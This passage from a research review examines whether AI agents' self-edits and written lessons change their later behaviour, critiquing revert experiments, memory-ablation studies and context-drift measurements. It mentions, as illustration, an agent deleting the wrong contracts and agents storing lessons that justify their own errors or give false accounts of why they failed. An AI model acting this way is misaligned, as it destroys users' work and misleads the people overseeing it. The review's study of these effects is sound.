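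Tallam compared each response with the control response for the same task and seed using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Tallam divided this number by the length of the longer text, so 0 means the texts are identical and 1 means no characters line up. For example, changing "Ask first." to "Act first." takes two substitutions in ten characters, a distance of 0.2. The distance is small even though the sentences give opposite advice, because the measure counts only character changes.

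Embedding distance is an attempt to compare meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two vectors a and b is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so their distance is 0.2. Real embeddings have many more numbers, but the calculation is the same. Tallam used the same OpenAI embedding model for both language models' responses.

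Anyone who has the responses can repeat these calculations without using a second model as a judge. However, distances are harder to interpret than a judge's scores because they don't show what kind of change occurred. A higher score for decisiveness means the judge rated the answer as more decisive, whereas an embedding distance of 0.15 could reflect a more decisive answer, a more cautious one, or a digression.

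The table shows the average distances from the control, along with the average length of the responses.

| Model | Condition | Length in characters | Edit distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Control | 1,580 | 0 | 0 |
| | Edit only | 508 | 0.774 | 0.153 |
| | Edit and memory | 318 | 0.829 | 0.196 |
| | Restored | 575 | 0.759 | 0.149 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Control | 1,726 | 0 | 0 |
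| | Edit only | 1,530 | 0.732 | 0.130 |
| | Edit and memory | 818 | 0.754 | 0.184 |
| | Restored | 1,143 | 0.717 | 0.145 |

For each task and seed, Tallam divided the restored response's distance by that of the response with the edit and memory in place, then averaged the 30 ratios for each model. Measured with embeddings, the average was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Haiku. Measured with edit distance, it was 0.92 and 0.95. All four averages met the rule for success that Tallam had written down two days before the run, even with intervals widened to allow for responses that share a seed.

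Tallam warns against taking the embedding ratios to mean that nearly four-fifths of the change survived, and the table gives good reasons for the warning.

### Why the ratios can be high without any lasting effect

The edit alone moved responses about as far from the control as any other condition did. Measured by embeddings, GPT-4o mini's edit-only responses were 0.153 from the control and its restored responses were 0.149. Haiku's restored responses were farther from the control than its edit-only ones, at 0.145 against 0.130. These results don't show whether the restored agent still behaved like the edited one, because Tallam reports only distances from the control, and two sets of responses can be equally far from the control but very different from each other. Measuring the distance between the restored and edit-only responses would show how similar they were.

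Response length distorts the edit distances, most clearly for GPT-4o mini. Its control responses averaged 1,580 characters and its restored ones 575. Turning a 575-character text into one of 1,580 characters takes at least 1,005 insertions, which alone gives a distance of 0.64. Tallam measured an average distance of 0.76, so length could account for most of it.

The memory may have caused the shortening. It consisted of 50 brief technical questions and answers, and a model that reads many short answers tends to answer briefly too. This could explain why GPT-4o mini's responses stayed short after Tallam removed the instruction to avoid caveats.

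Tallam considers the order of the edit distances consistent with a pure length effect on both models, but Haiku's results don't quite fit. Its edit-only responses were much closer to the control in length than its restored ones, yet slightly farther from it in edit distance. They scored 0.73 despite being only 11% shorter than the control. Any two separately worded answers to the same question may produce a distance of around 0.7.

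Tallam gives the embedding distances more weight because cosine distance doesn't depend on length. Embeddings reduce the effect of text length but don't remove it, because cosine distance is unaffected only by the length of the vectors. A response cut to a third of its size has usually lost some of its points, which will probably change its vector's direction.

### A control compared with itself

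The control's distance is 0 in the table because Tallam compared each control response with itself. Tallam counts all the distance in the other rows as drift, but a model's answers vary from run to run, so some of that distance would have appeared without any edit or memory.

If neither the edit nor the memory had any effect, the responses in the other three conditions would just be more answers to the same question, all at roughly the same distance from the control. Dividing one such distance by another gives a ratio of about 1, so the experiment could appear to show almost complete persistence. It would also pass Tallam's rule, which required the ratio to be reliably above 0.30.

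In the real experiment, the edit clearly changed GPT-4o mini's responses, which shrank to a third of their length, but we don't know how much of each distance was noise. A researcher could find out by running the control again with new seeds, measuring the distance between the two sets of control responses, and using that distance as the baseline instead of 0.

The next table shows how much this could matter. The first column contains invented values for the distance between two control responses. The other columns show the results of subtracting that value from the average embedding distances for the restored condition and for edit and memory, then dividing one difference by the other.

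| Assumed distance between two controls | Ratio, GPT-4o mini | Ratio, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

(The top row differs slightly from Tallam's 0.78 and 0.80 because it divides the averages instead of averaging the separate ratios.) Subtraction is a rough correction, since distances between texts don't simply add. Even so, the same data could mean that most of the change remained or that hardly any did, depending on a number Tallam doesn't report.

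Tallam might be able to make a first estimate without any new responses by comparing the three control responses already collected for each task and model, one per seed. This works only if the seeds produced different texts, which is easy to check.

A coding experiment shows how large ordinary variation can be. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether reminding a small agent of its last finding helped it fix software. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved four more with reminders than without. When the researchers ran the agent without reminders a second time, its success rate changed by 6.3 percentage points, as much as the apparent benefit of reminders on one of the computing platforms. In that run, the agent also solved all five tasks that it had previously solved only with reminders. On 50 new tasks, it solved 23 without reminders and 18 with them. With only one control run, a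 reader could easily have mistaken the first result for a small benefit.

### What the restored agent had in its context

A more basic problem with the second experiment is that the agents didn't write the 50 questions and answers in their memory. Tallam's team prepared them in advance and gave the same ones to every agent with a memory. The items covered general software topics and didn't overlap with the tasks. This fixed the weakness of the first experiment, where the memory had contained explicit instructions to give decisive answers.

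But fixing the memory also removed the way an edit could have a lasting effect. The ratchet works only if the agent stores different things because of its edited self-description, and a fixed memory holds the same 50 items whatever the self-description contains. In the restored condition, the model received the original self-description, the 50 items and a task, which is exactly the text it would have received if nobody had edited the self-description.

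These models keep nothing from one request to the next, so an edit that left no trace in the text they receive can't have influenced the response. So the ratios of 0.78 and 0.80 compare the effect of adding 50 technical questions to a careful prompt with the effect of adding them to a decisive one, and can't measure how much of an edit survives its removal.

### Clearing the memory

Tallam has planned a larger study with two further conditions. In one, the researcher restores the original self-description and also clears the memory. If the original behaviour returns only when the memory is also cleared, then the memory was sustaining the change.

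With a stateless model, however, restoring the self-description and emptying the memory reproduces the control, which has the original self-description, no memory and the same task. Tallam acknowledges this. Behaviour "returns" because the researcher has run the control again with identical input. OpenAI's service accepts a seed, so the same request with the same seed should give the same response and a distance of 0. Anthropic's doesn't, so Haiku's responses could still differ slightly by chance.

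The researcher can instead run this condition with fresh seeds and use it as the second control sample that the earlier experiment lacked.

Clearing the memory of an agent that works with real files can be a useful test because something may survive. OpenClaw keeps daily notes as well as its main memory file, and a researcher who empties one could forget the other. The agent may also have changed its tools or settings. Ding and colleagues treat recoverability as something researchers should check for each piece of an agent's state, including whatever the agent derived from it and any decisions it affected. Undoing such changes can be difficult. In *EvoUndo* (2026), a model modified the software around agents in 600 tasks, and 197 of the modifications that improved performance failed a check on whether they could be undone. A standard repair procedure fixed none of the 197.

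Clearing a memory can also show that it had little effect. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied the method to robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions. In a shell game, the robots succeeded 86.5% of the time on a second attempt, whether or not the researchers had cleared the records of the first. The researchers also replaced stored memories, and using one that held a different fact had no clear effect beyond that of using one that held the same fact. Some of the apparent response to a memory's content may therefore be a response to the disturbance of changing the memory.

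### Replacing the memory with filler

The other planned condition addresses that kind of disturbance by replacing the memory with inert text that has the same number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads). This separates the effect of the memory's content from the effect of its length.

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) describes a strict version of the method, in which the researchers padded every condition, including the one without memory, to the same total length. Such a control is easy to get wrong. The researchers disclose that their software sometimes reused a stored response from the condition without memory for a second comparison, even though the padding there was different.

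To decide whether memory drives the change, Tallam would divide the restored agent's distance from the control by the distance of the agent with a cleared memory. For a seeded OpenAI model, that second distance should be 0, so the ratio is undefined. If this happens throughout, Tallam plans to count it as a sign that the memory text drives the drift. But almost any 50 items would change at least a few characters of the response and produce the same sign, which makes the filler condition very important to the analysis. If filler under the original self-description moves responses as far as the 50 questions do, the extra text is the likely explanation. If the questions move them much farther, their content or their short-answer style is probably responsible.

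The study would collect 2,700 responses by running three models on ten tasks of each of three kinds, under six conditions and with five seeds. Tallam has already cut the plan from four models to three and from three model families to two. The study seems to have no published results as of autumn 2026. Since it fixes the new conditions but apparently keeps a prepared memory, it would show more clearly how stored text changes responses, but not whether an edit's effects last after the edit is removed.

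### What a test of a real self-edit would need

The researcher wrote the edited self-description in both experiments, so neither tested a full self-edit, in which the agent chooses the new text and then builds up its own memory while acting on it. The first experiment came closer because the software around the model could select which exchanges to store, but the user's requests were the same five prepared messages.

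A better design would start with two copies of the same agent snapshot. The researcher would edit the self-description of only one copy, then put both through the same sessions with the same users, with each copy writing its own memories. At the end, the researcher would restore the original self-description in the edited copy and give both copies the same new tasks. Their self-descriptions would then be identical, and any differences in their memories would be due to the edit or chance. The researcher would estimate the effect of chance by running several pairs of unedited copies.

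The edit's effect would have outlasted its text if, after the revert, the edited copies still behaved more differently from the unedited copies than the unedited copies did from each other. The researcher could then swap memories between the edited and unedited copies. If the difference in behavior moved with the memories, that would be strong evidence for the ratchet.

The effect of undoing an edit is harder to interpret when the agent wrote the edit itself, because agents usually revise their self-descriptions in response to an event and may store a record of that event too. The agent that deleted the wrong contracts would have both the new line about ambiguous requests and a note about the user's complaint. Restoring the old self-description removes the line but leaves the note, and the agent may well keep asking about ambiguous requests because of it.

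Tallam's approach avoids this problem because the experimenter writes the edit, so nothing in the agent's history led to it. When the agent writes the edit, the comparison copy should go through the same incident and store the same note, but the software should block its change to the self-description. Since the note would affect both copies equally, any difference between them would come from the edited line and what followed from it.

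## Whether written reflections guide later behaviour

Suppose the agent that deleted the wrong contracts asks for clarification more often in the month after it writes its line about ambiguous requests. The lesson may not have caused this improvement, even though it describes it exactly. Agents tend to write lessons after unusually bad sessions, and the session after an unusually bad one will usually go better whether or not the agent writes anything down.

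In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026) report on a working software team whose coding agents load a shared file of rules at the start of every session. When a reviewer catches a mistake that could plausibly recur, an engineer adds a rule against it. Over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions, the file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18. For nine kinds of error that had a rule, Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty counted 74 later exposures and no recurrences.

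The study counts every later session as an exposure, so a rule from the first session has ten exposures, even though only four of the 11 sessions consisted mainly of writing new code. It also doesn't report how often each error occurred before its rule was written. An error that occurs in one session in ten has a 43% chance of not occurring in eight sessions, even without a rule. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty had no comparison group and present the result as observational. Most of the rules also didn't come from the agents' own reflections. Of the 18 rules, seven came from human reviewers, four from automated review tools, three from failures in production, and only four from the agents' own analysis.

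To show that a written lesson changed an agent's later behaviour, a researcher has to alter the lesson itself. Comparing agents with and without a memory isn't enough, because a memory system also adds records of old tasks, instructions for using them, headings, and more text overall.

### Altering the records and the lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored text directly. They call an agent "faithful" to its experience if changing the experience changes what the agent does. They presented the work, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

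The tests covered four memory systems. ExpeL gathers experience from practice tasks in advance, then gives the model both raw experience (step-by-step records of earlier tasks) and condensed experience (short lessons drawn from such records). Dynamic Cheatsheet updates a compact memory after each task. ReasoningBank supplies only condensed experience, and G-Memory supplies both kinds to teams of agents. The tests used 13 language models and nine environments, from factual questions and competition mathematics to online shopping and a text simulation of household chores.

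In one example from question answering, the raw record shows an agent searching for two men in turn to find out which died first. The condensed lesson is to look up an exact name when search results conflict. The table shows what the model received in place of the record and in place of the lesson.

| Experience | Intervention | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Empty | The line that introduces past examples, with no examples after it |
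| Raw | Shuffled | The same steps in a random order |
| Raw | Irrelevant | The record of an unrelated task, in the same format |
| Condensed | Empty | The line that introduces past lessons, with no lessons after it |
| Condensed | Corrupted | The same lessons with error tags in place of some words |
| Condensed | Irrelevant | General remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
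| Condensed | Filler | Dots, asterisks and other symbols |

Zhao and colleagues also ran the agents with the whole section removed, including its introductory line. If agents do better with an empty section that keeps this line than with no section, the line alone has some effect.

### Raw records mattered more than lessons

In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the raw records lowered success substantially on most tasks, and emptying them or replacing them with irrelevant ones had a similar effect. Changing the lessons usually made little difference.

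In the household simulation, G-Memory agents using Qwen3-235B-A22B completed 78.4% of 134 tasks. Some of their raw records came from a collection prepared in advance, and replacing these with irrelevant ones lowered success to 47.8%, a loss of 41 tasks. Emptying the records that the agents had gathered themselves reduced the original total by nine tasks, and replacing the lessons with symbols reduced it by one. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the agents' own records lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

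The lessons had a weak effect in ExpeL too. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 factual questions, the unaltered system scored 53, and versions with altered lessons scored 47 to 56. Zhao and colleagues also compared six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models did better overall but were no more sensitive to changes in their lessons. This is a little surprising because each model in ExpeL writes its own lessons, and a larger model should write better ones.

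The oddest result came from ReasoningBank, which gives its model lessons but no raw records, so the model has no richer source to draw on. Removing the lessons made Gemini 2.5 Flash less successful on all four groups of web tasks. But corrupted lessons, irrelevant remarks and rows of symbols worked about as well as the real lessons, and occasionally slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from something superficial, such as the presence of a block of text. If they're right, an agent can appear to learn from experience when meaningless text would have helped it just as much.

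Chance may explain part of this. The two smallest groups had 106 and 109 tasks, and a success rate measured on about 100 tasks has a standard error of up to five percentage points. A lesson that raised the success rate by three or four points could easily go undetected. Chance is a less likely explanation for the losses from removal, since they occurred in all four groups.

The interventions on raw and condensed experience aren't quite equivalent. In the printed example of an irrelevant raw record, the agent is asked where somebody's father was born, searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". A model that imitates this record could do worse than a model with no record. The irrelevant condensed lesson, by contrast, is a harmless remark about art. Shuffling the steps of a raw record can also mislead the model, because it may show the agent answering before it has searched. So some of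 the damage from altering raw records may come from bad examples rather than from the loss of good ones.

The corrupted lesson, however, is still readable. It keeps the advice to "perform a lookup for the exact name", so a model that had been using the lesson could go on using it. The irrelevant and filler versions are better tests of content, but in the printed example they're far shorter than the original, so they also change the prompt's length. These problems don't undermine the finding that raw records help, because removing the records altogether also did harm. But the contrast between records and lessons is less certain than it appears from the success rates.

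### Why a lesson might have little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that many lessons are too vague or don't fit the task. They collected cases in which ReasoningBank succeeded without lessons and failed with them, and sorted the failures by type. In some, a lesson distracted the agent from the user's goal. In others, the agent trusted an assumption that didn't match the page, or drew a conclusion without checking it. Such distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the website, and for 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

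Another proposed cause is that models give more weight to what has just happened in the current task than to retrieved text. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the prompt affects the model's output. Their method approximates a technique called integrated gradients. For a part of the prompt S, the score is roughly

$$s(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert_2$$

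Here e is the vector that represents token i, and L measures how badly the model predicts the output. A high score means a tiny change to the tokens in S would change the prediction a lot. In ExpeL with Qwen3 models, lessons scored low throughout, raw records scored moderately, and the record of the current task had the highest scores in the model's later layers.

These scores are hard to interpret because they come only from the prompt just before the agent's last action. Suppose a lesson leads an agent to search for an exact name at the start, and the agent finds the right page. By the last action, the effect of the lesson is already part of the current record, so the calculation attributes that effect to the record.

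The third proposed cause is that some tasks don't require any experience, because a model that already knows the relevant facts gains little from a record of how it answered something else. On two sets of questions that combine several facts, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B scored 62 and 48 out of 100. Under all seven interventions, it scored 63 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second, so neither raw nor condensed experience made much difference. On two benchmarks of difficult science and engineering questions, altering lessons affected performance about as much as altering raw records.

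### Changed actions behind an unchanged score

Zhao and colleagues report a failure in which a lesson clearly affected an agent's behaviour and made the result worse, which is evidence against the idea that agents ignore their lessons. A user asked what refund to expect from an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. The agent recalled a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, so it reported a visible total of $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened the order and gave the correct figure, $365.42.

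An average success rate can hide the effect of written lessons on individual tasks. If the lessons make an agent succeed at eight tasks out of 100 and fail at eight others, removing the lessons leaves the average unchanged even though 16 outcomes change. Researchers can detect these changes by comparing results task by task, or by comparing the agent's actions. They also need to run the unaltered version a second time to see how much varies by chance.

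*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured which of two tools an agent chose, rather than its success rate. In each of 256 scenarios, the agent does a routine job, such as sending invoices, and a log shows that one tool is more reliable. In the main condition, an earlier run used the more reliable tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the earlier run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

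The 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average when given the lesson from the chance failure. They did so 0.4% of the time when that lesson was replaced with an irrelevant fact or with a lesson the same model had written from a successful run. The log and the reported failure were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the memory item. Nakayashiki publicly registered the analysis before the main run, so he couldn't have picked this comparison after seeing the results.

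This effect would have looked small if measured by success rate. The better tools worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse ones in 50% to 70%. Using the midpoints, a wrong choice lowers the chance of success by about 27 points. An extra 11% of wrong choices would therefore lower overall success by only about three points, which could easily go undetected in a benchmark of 100 tasks.

The experiment may also explain why good lessons seem to have so little effect. The models already chose the better tool almost every time, so a lesson from a success could hardly improve their choices. A lesson could change a model's behaviour much only if it recommended something the model wouldn't otherwise do. Similarly, the line about ambiguous requests will seem to have no effect on a model that would have asked for clarification anyway.

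Individual models differed widely from the average. After reading the lesson from the failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was much smaller when the log included a sentence stating that failures are independent. Without that sentence, a cautious agent might reasonably suspect that the tool had broken. The tasks were artificial, the agent read a single lesson once in each session, and nothing was at stake beyond the first choice of tool.

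### When rewriting the instructions helps

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) tested whether reflection helps on tasks an agent hasn't seen before. One copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was the actor and attempted tasks in a simulated house or a simple grid game. A second copy, the reflector, read the records of three or five attempts and rewrote the actor's system prompt. The actor then used the new prompt to try new tasks of the same type. After ten rounds, the researchers kept whichever of the ten prompts scored best on a fixed set of validation tasks. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with different seeds.

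The researchers also trained some reflectors to write better prompts. This training changes the reflector's weights, so the setup with an untrained reflector is closer to ordinary self-editing. The actor's weights stayed fixed in both cases.

The best prompts usually beat the initial one, but the comparison is biased in their favour because Shalev and colleagues chose the winning prompt by its score on the same tasks that they used to report the result. Even if rewriting had no effect, the highest of ten noisy scores would beat the average, by about 1.54 standard deviations on average if the noise were normally distributed. The third column in the table adds that amount to the initial prompt's average, using the reported spread of that prompt's scores. All figures are success rates in percent, for reflectors that read three attempts per round.

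| Task type | Initial prompt | Best of ten expected from luck | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House: cool an object and place it | 13.3 | 19.9 | 42.4 | 49.2 |
| House: find two objects and place them | 27.7 | 37.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 |
| Grid: cross a dark room | 35.0 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 51.9 |
| Grid: find and read an item | 29.1 | 39.0 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| Grid: put on an item | 24.8 | 32.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
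| Grid: use a wand | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 14.1 |

This rough estimate suggests that luck and selection could account for most of the untrained reflector's gains. The cooling task is an obvious exception, with success rising from 13.3% to 42.4%. One of the trained reflectors' prompts for that task includes an instruction to look for places such as the fridge, which is concrete information the actor seemed to lack. Trained and untrained reflectors both had ten chances, so selection doesn't bias the comparison between them. The trained ones did better on five of the six task types.

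Reflecting on experience may not have caused even the large gain. A model asked to improve a prompt for cooling objects might mention the fridge without reading any records of earlier attempts. The researchers could have tested this by having a reflector rewrite the prompt without seeing any attempts, or with attempts from a different type of task.

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that meet each task only once and add what they learn to a written playbook. On AppWorld, where tasks resemble one another and reuse the same interfaces, Hu tried two new versions of the component that updates the playbook, one of which kept its own memory. Neither reliably beat the simpler method. With a smaller model, the version with a memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse. On Toolathlon,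 a harder benchmark with more varied tasks, agents that kept a playbook showed no consistent advantage over agents that didn't.

Hu then examined 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. All 74 reports described a problem with the benchmark, and only 35 also described a supported fault in the agent's work. Hu selected tasks with many failures, so these figures don't describe the benchmark as a whole. On the other 39 tasks, the audit found no supported fault in the agent's work, so if an agent had looked for its own mistake and written a lesson from it, the lesson could well have been wrong.

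### How a false lesson confirms itself

Suppose the agent that deleted the contracts misreads the complaint as being about the missing backup, and writes "back up old versions before deleting them". When the user next asks it to clean up a folder, it makes a backup and deletes the files. The user doesn't notice for weeks, so the agent records a success and adds that deleting with a backup works well. Both notes come from the same misunderstanding, though the second appears to be independent evidence for the first.

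In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent does something wrong and then stores a lesson that recommends or justifies the mistake. The term doesn't cover an accurate record of a failure. In their example, the rules forbid paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it performed the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, still using the certificates.

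To estimate how common such lessons are, annotators compared stored lessons with the records behind them, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. The lessons came from customer-service tasks with at least one failed attempt. When the agent reflected on its own single attempt, 22% of the lessons endorsed an error. Zhu and colleagues then had two models attempt each task, a third model write the lessons, and the first two vote on them. Of the lessons that both approved, 5% endorsed an error. But in a separate test, this stricter review also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

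They also ran one of the more direct tests of a stored lesson's effect. They chose tasks on which the agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be false, then kept, removed or corrected that lesson while leaving the other retrieved lessons unchanged.

| Version of the lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original, false | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
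| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Each row covers 60 runs. The false lesson made the error more likely, but the agent still repeated the error in 30% of runs without the lesson, presumably because the tendencies that caused the original mistake were still there. The results show that the content of a lesson can affect both actions and success. They don't show how much an average lesson matters, because Zhu and colleagues chose cases with a false lesson that the agent was known to retrieve.

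An agent that judges its own work has few ways to discover that a lesson it has written is wrong. ReasoningBank, for example, uses a judge model to decide whether a task succeeded, then asks for either a success lesson or a failure lesson. If the judge is wrong, the agent writes a sensible lesson from a false premise. Ding and colleagues use the term "the missing gate" for a step in which software would validate new state before storing it. Errors are even harder to discover when they lead the agent to avoid an action, because an agent that decides a certain command always fails will stop using it and never see it work.

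*Honest Lying* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that follow the Reflexion design, which write confident but false accounts of why they failed and keep using them even when the task provides evidence against them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that only affects later actions from one that also enters new lessons. Once the agent has written a new lesson from those actions, deleting the original may not remove the error. Revert tests have the same problem, because undoing an edit to an agent's self-description may leave in place the notes the agent stored while following the edited version.

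Changing the instructions for writing lessons may make agents less likely to choose the worse tool after a chance failure. When Nakayashiki added a note asking the model to judge whether a decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time, the rate of such choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell further, to 3.1%, when the model received the same neutral instructions after successes as after failures and could answer that nothing needed to change. Neither method helped every model.

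### What a journal adds to the problem

All of these experiments alter short lessons, task records, rules or system prompts rather than entries in a free-form journal, so their results don't show whether rereading a journal changes how an agent behaves.

The closest evidence concerns the simulated town in Generative Agents. Du reports that characters planned coherently over several days with the reflection component, but began repeating themselves within 48 simulated hours without it. Removing the component takes away both the reflections and the process of writing them, so the result can't show whether the characters needed the content of the reflections. The same limitation applies to removing all the lessons from ReasoningBank, which also lowered performance.

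A journal entry is also harder to classify than a lesson. "I moved the signed contracts to a new folder after she confirmed the two names" is close to raw experience, while "I want to be more careful with other people's work" is a very general form of condensed experience. If Zhao and colleagues' findings apply to journals, the account of the contracts should affect later behaviour more than the resolution does. A researcher could test this by preparing two copies of the journal, one with only the accounts of events and one with only the reflections. The researcher could also include entries about invented events to test whether the agent acts on what it reads or would have behaved the same way anyway.

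### Four copies of the same agent

The agent with the line about ambiguous requests can serve for a direct test. The researcher makes four copies of its files, identical except for that line:

- one keeps the agent's own lesson;
- one has a lesson that another agent wrote after a different mistake, such as "convert times to the user's time zone before booking";
- one has an irrelevant statement with the same number of tokens, such as a remark about the office kettle;
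- one has no text in that place.

Each copy then receives the same 60 ambiguous requests, each in a new session. A judge that isn't told which copy wrote a reply decides whether the agent asked for clarification first. The comparisons below use invented results, in which the copies asked 39, 24, 21 and 18 times.

| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Own lesson and no lesson | 21 | The total effect of adding the line |
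| Filler and no lesson | 3 | The effect of having some text there |
| Another agent's lesson and filler | 3 | The effect of reading advice of any kind |
| Own lesson and another agent's lesson | 15 | The effect of this particular advice |

The last three differences add up to the first. In this example, most of the effect comes from what the lesson advises. If the filler copy had asked 37 times, the result would resemble what Zhao and colleagues found with ReasoningBank, and the lesson's content would explain little of the effect. Nakayashiki's experiment comes close to this design, but every session received some memory item, so it can't isolate the effect of adding one.

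The other agent's lesson needs to concern a different kind of mistake. If that agent had also deleted files by mistake and written similar advice, the comparison would instead test whether an agent responds better to its own wording. Testing that would require a separate copy of the agent.

The researcher should also include some clear requests, because an agent that asks about everything would score perfectly on the 60 ambiguous ones but be very annoying to work with. The software should also log the text that each session loaded.

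The note about the user's complaint is a larger problem because, if it stays in all four copies, the test measures only what the lesson adds to a record of the incident. That may be very little if agents rely mainly on raw experience. Removing the note would let the researcher measure the effect of the lesson alone. Running the test both ways takes eight copies and would show whether the lesson can replace the record, which matters because many memory systems keep the summary and discard the details.

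During the test, the software should prevent the copies from writing to memory, or their memories will start to differ in other ways. Afterwards the researcher can let them write again and carry on with ordinary work. If the copies without the lesson write much the same one after their next mistake, deleting it from an agent's files will remove it only until the agent makes another mistake.

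## Changes in behaviour that occur without a self-edit

An agent can start asking for clarification more often in a month when nobody has changed its files. The company that hosts the model may have replaced it, or the researcher may have run the first test in a fresh session and the second in the middle of a long job. If the agent had also edited its self-description that month, the edit would look like the cause.

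### An agent that cannot edit itself

The best protection against this mistake is a no-edit comparison agent. It starts from the same snapshot as the agent under study and does the same tasks over the same period, but its changes to its self-description never take effect. Take the agent that asked about 6 of 20 ambiguous requests before its edit and 13 of 20 a week later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a no-edit copy went from 6 to 11 in the same week. The edit can then account for only two of the seven extra questions:

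$$(13-6)-(11-6)=2$$

The researcher has to make the copies before anyone knows which agents will edit themselves. The MicroVerse agents that never revised their profiles would make a poor comparison group, because they may have had fewer notable experiences or given their memories lower scores.

Blocking an edit is difficult because the attempt can leave traces that the agent later reads. If the software returns an error, the agent may store a note about the refusal, and later sessions will load that note. If the software reports success but discards the new text, the agent may read in its notes that it added a line and then fail to find it. MicroVerse would be fairly easy to adapt because, as Ng and colleagues built it, a profile can change only during reflection. The software could let an agent reflect as usual and then discard the revision, but the comparison copy would still read the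 reflection message, whose wording may suggest a change. Raising the threshold instead would remove the reflection along with the edit.

A no-edit copy also helps researchers detect cases in which the behaviour changed before the edit. An agent that has begun to ask more questions for some other reason may well describe itself, a few days later, as an agent that asks questions. The copy can't identify the other reason, so researchers need a separate control for each possible cause.

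### The text already in a session

A model's answers depend on everything in its context, including hours of unrelated work. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such work changes the way a model talks about itself. They released the first version in May 2026 and have since extended it. (This Ding is not the first author of *Always-On Agents*.)

The main test used a recording of a real session of 9,643 agent steps in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At 12 points in the recording, the researchers copied the conversation, added an unrelated question such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?", and deleted the copy after the model answered, so no question could affect the next one. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the reserved manner of a trained assistant that disclaims having preferences and 0 meant a personal claim with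 no hedging. In the filler control, neutral text of the same length replaced the session. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
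| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Haiku 4.5, which ran every agent in MicroVerse and produced half the responses in Tallam's second experiment, had one of the largest gaps. Of the 22 models tested on plain factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 had no gap, so the real session didn't simply make the models worse at answering.

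A model can seem stable on one measure and change a great deal on another. The gap for Opus 4.1 was small, but its score of 0.88 after filler left little room to fall. On a different test, which asked for a single command and no introduction, its typical answer was seven to ten times as long after a real session as after filler.

Compaction did not reliably undo the shift, even though it replaces the older conversation with a summary. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03. Ding and colleagues had decided in advance that a change of less than 0.08 would be too small to matter.

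The shift also seems to appear early rather than build up gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it at the first step of the session and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25. In the 57 sessions, it was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. A shuffled or unrelated session had about the same effect as the real history. The presence of any agent work in the context seems to matter more than how long the agent has been working or what happened to it.

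The size of the shift is uncertain. In the 57-session replication, which used Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.17 when scored by the main judge model, but the averages from five judge models ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed much more closely on which models shift most than on the size of the shift.

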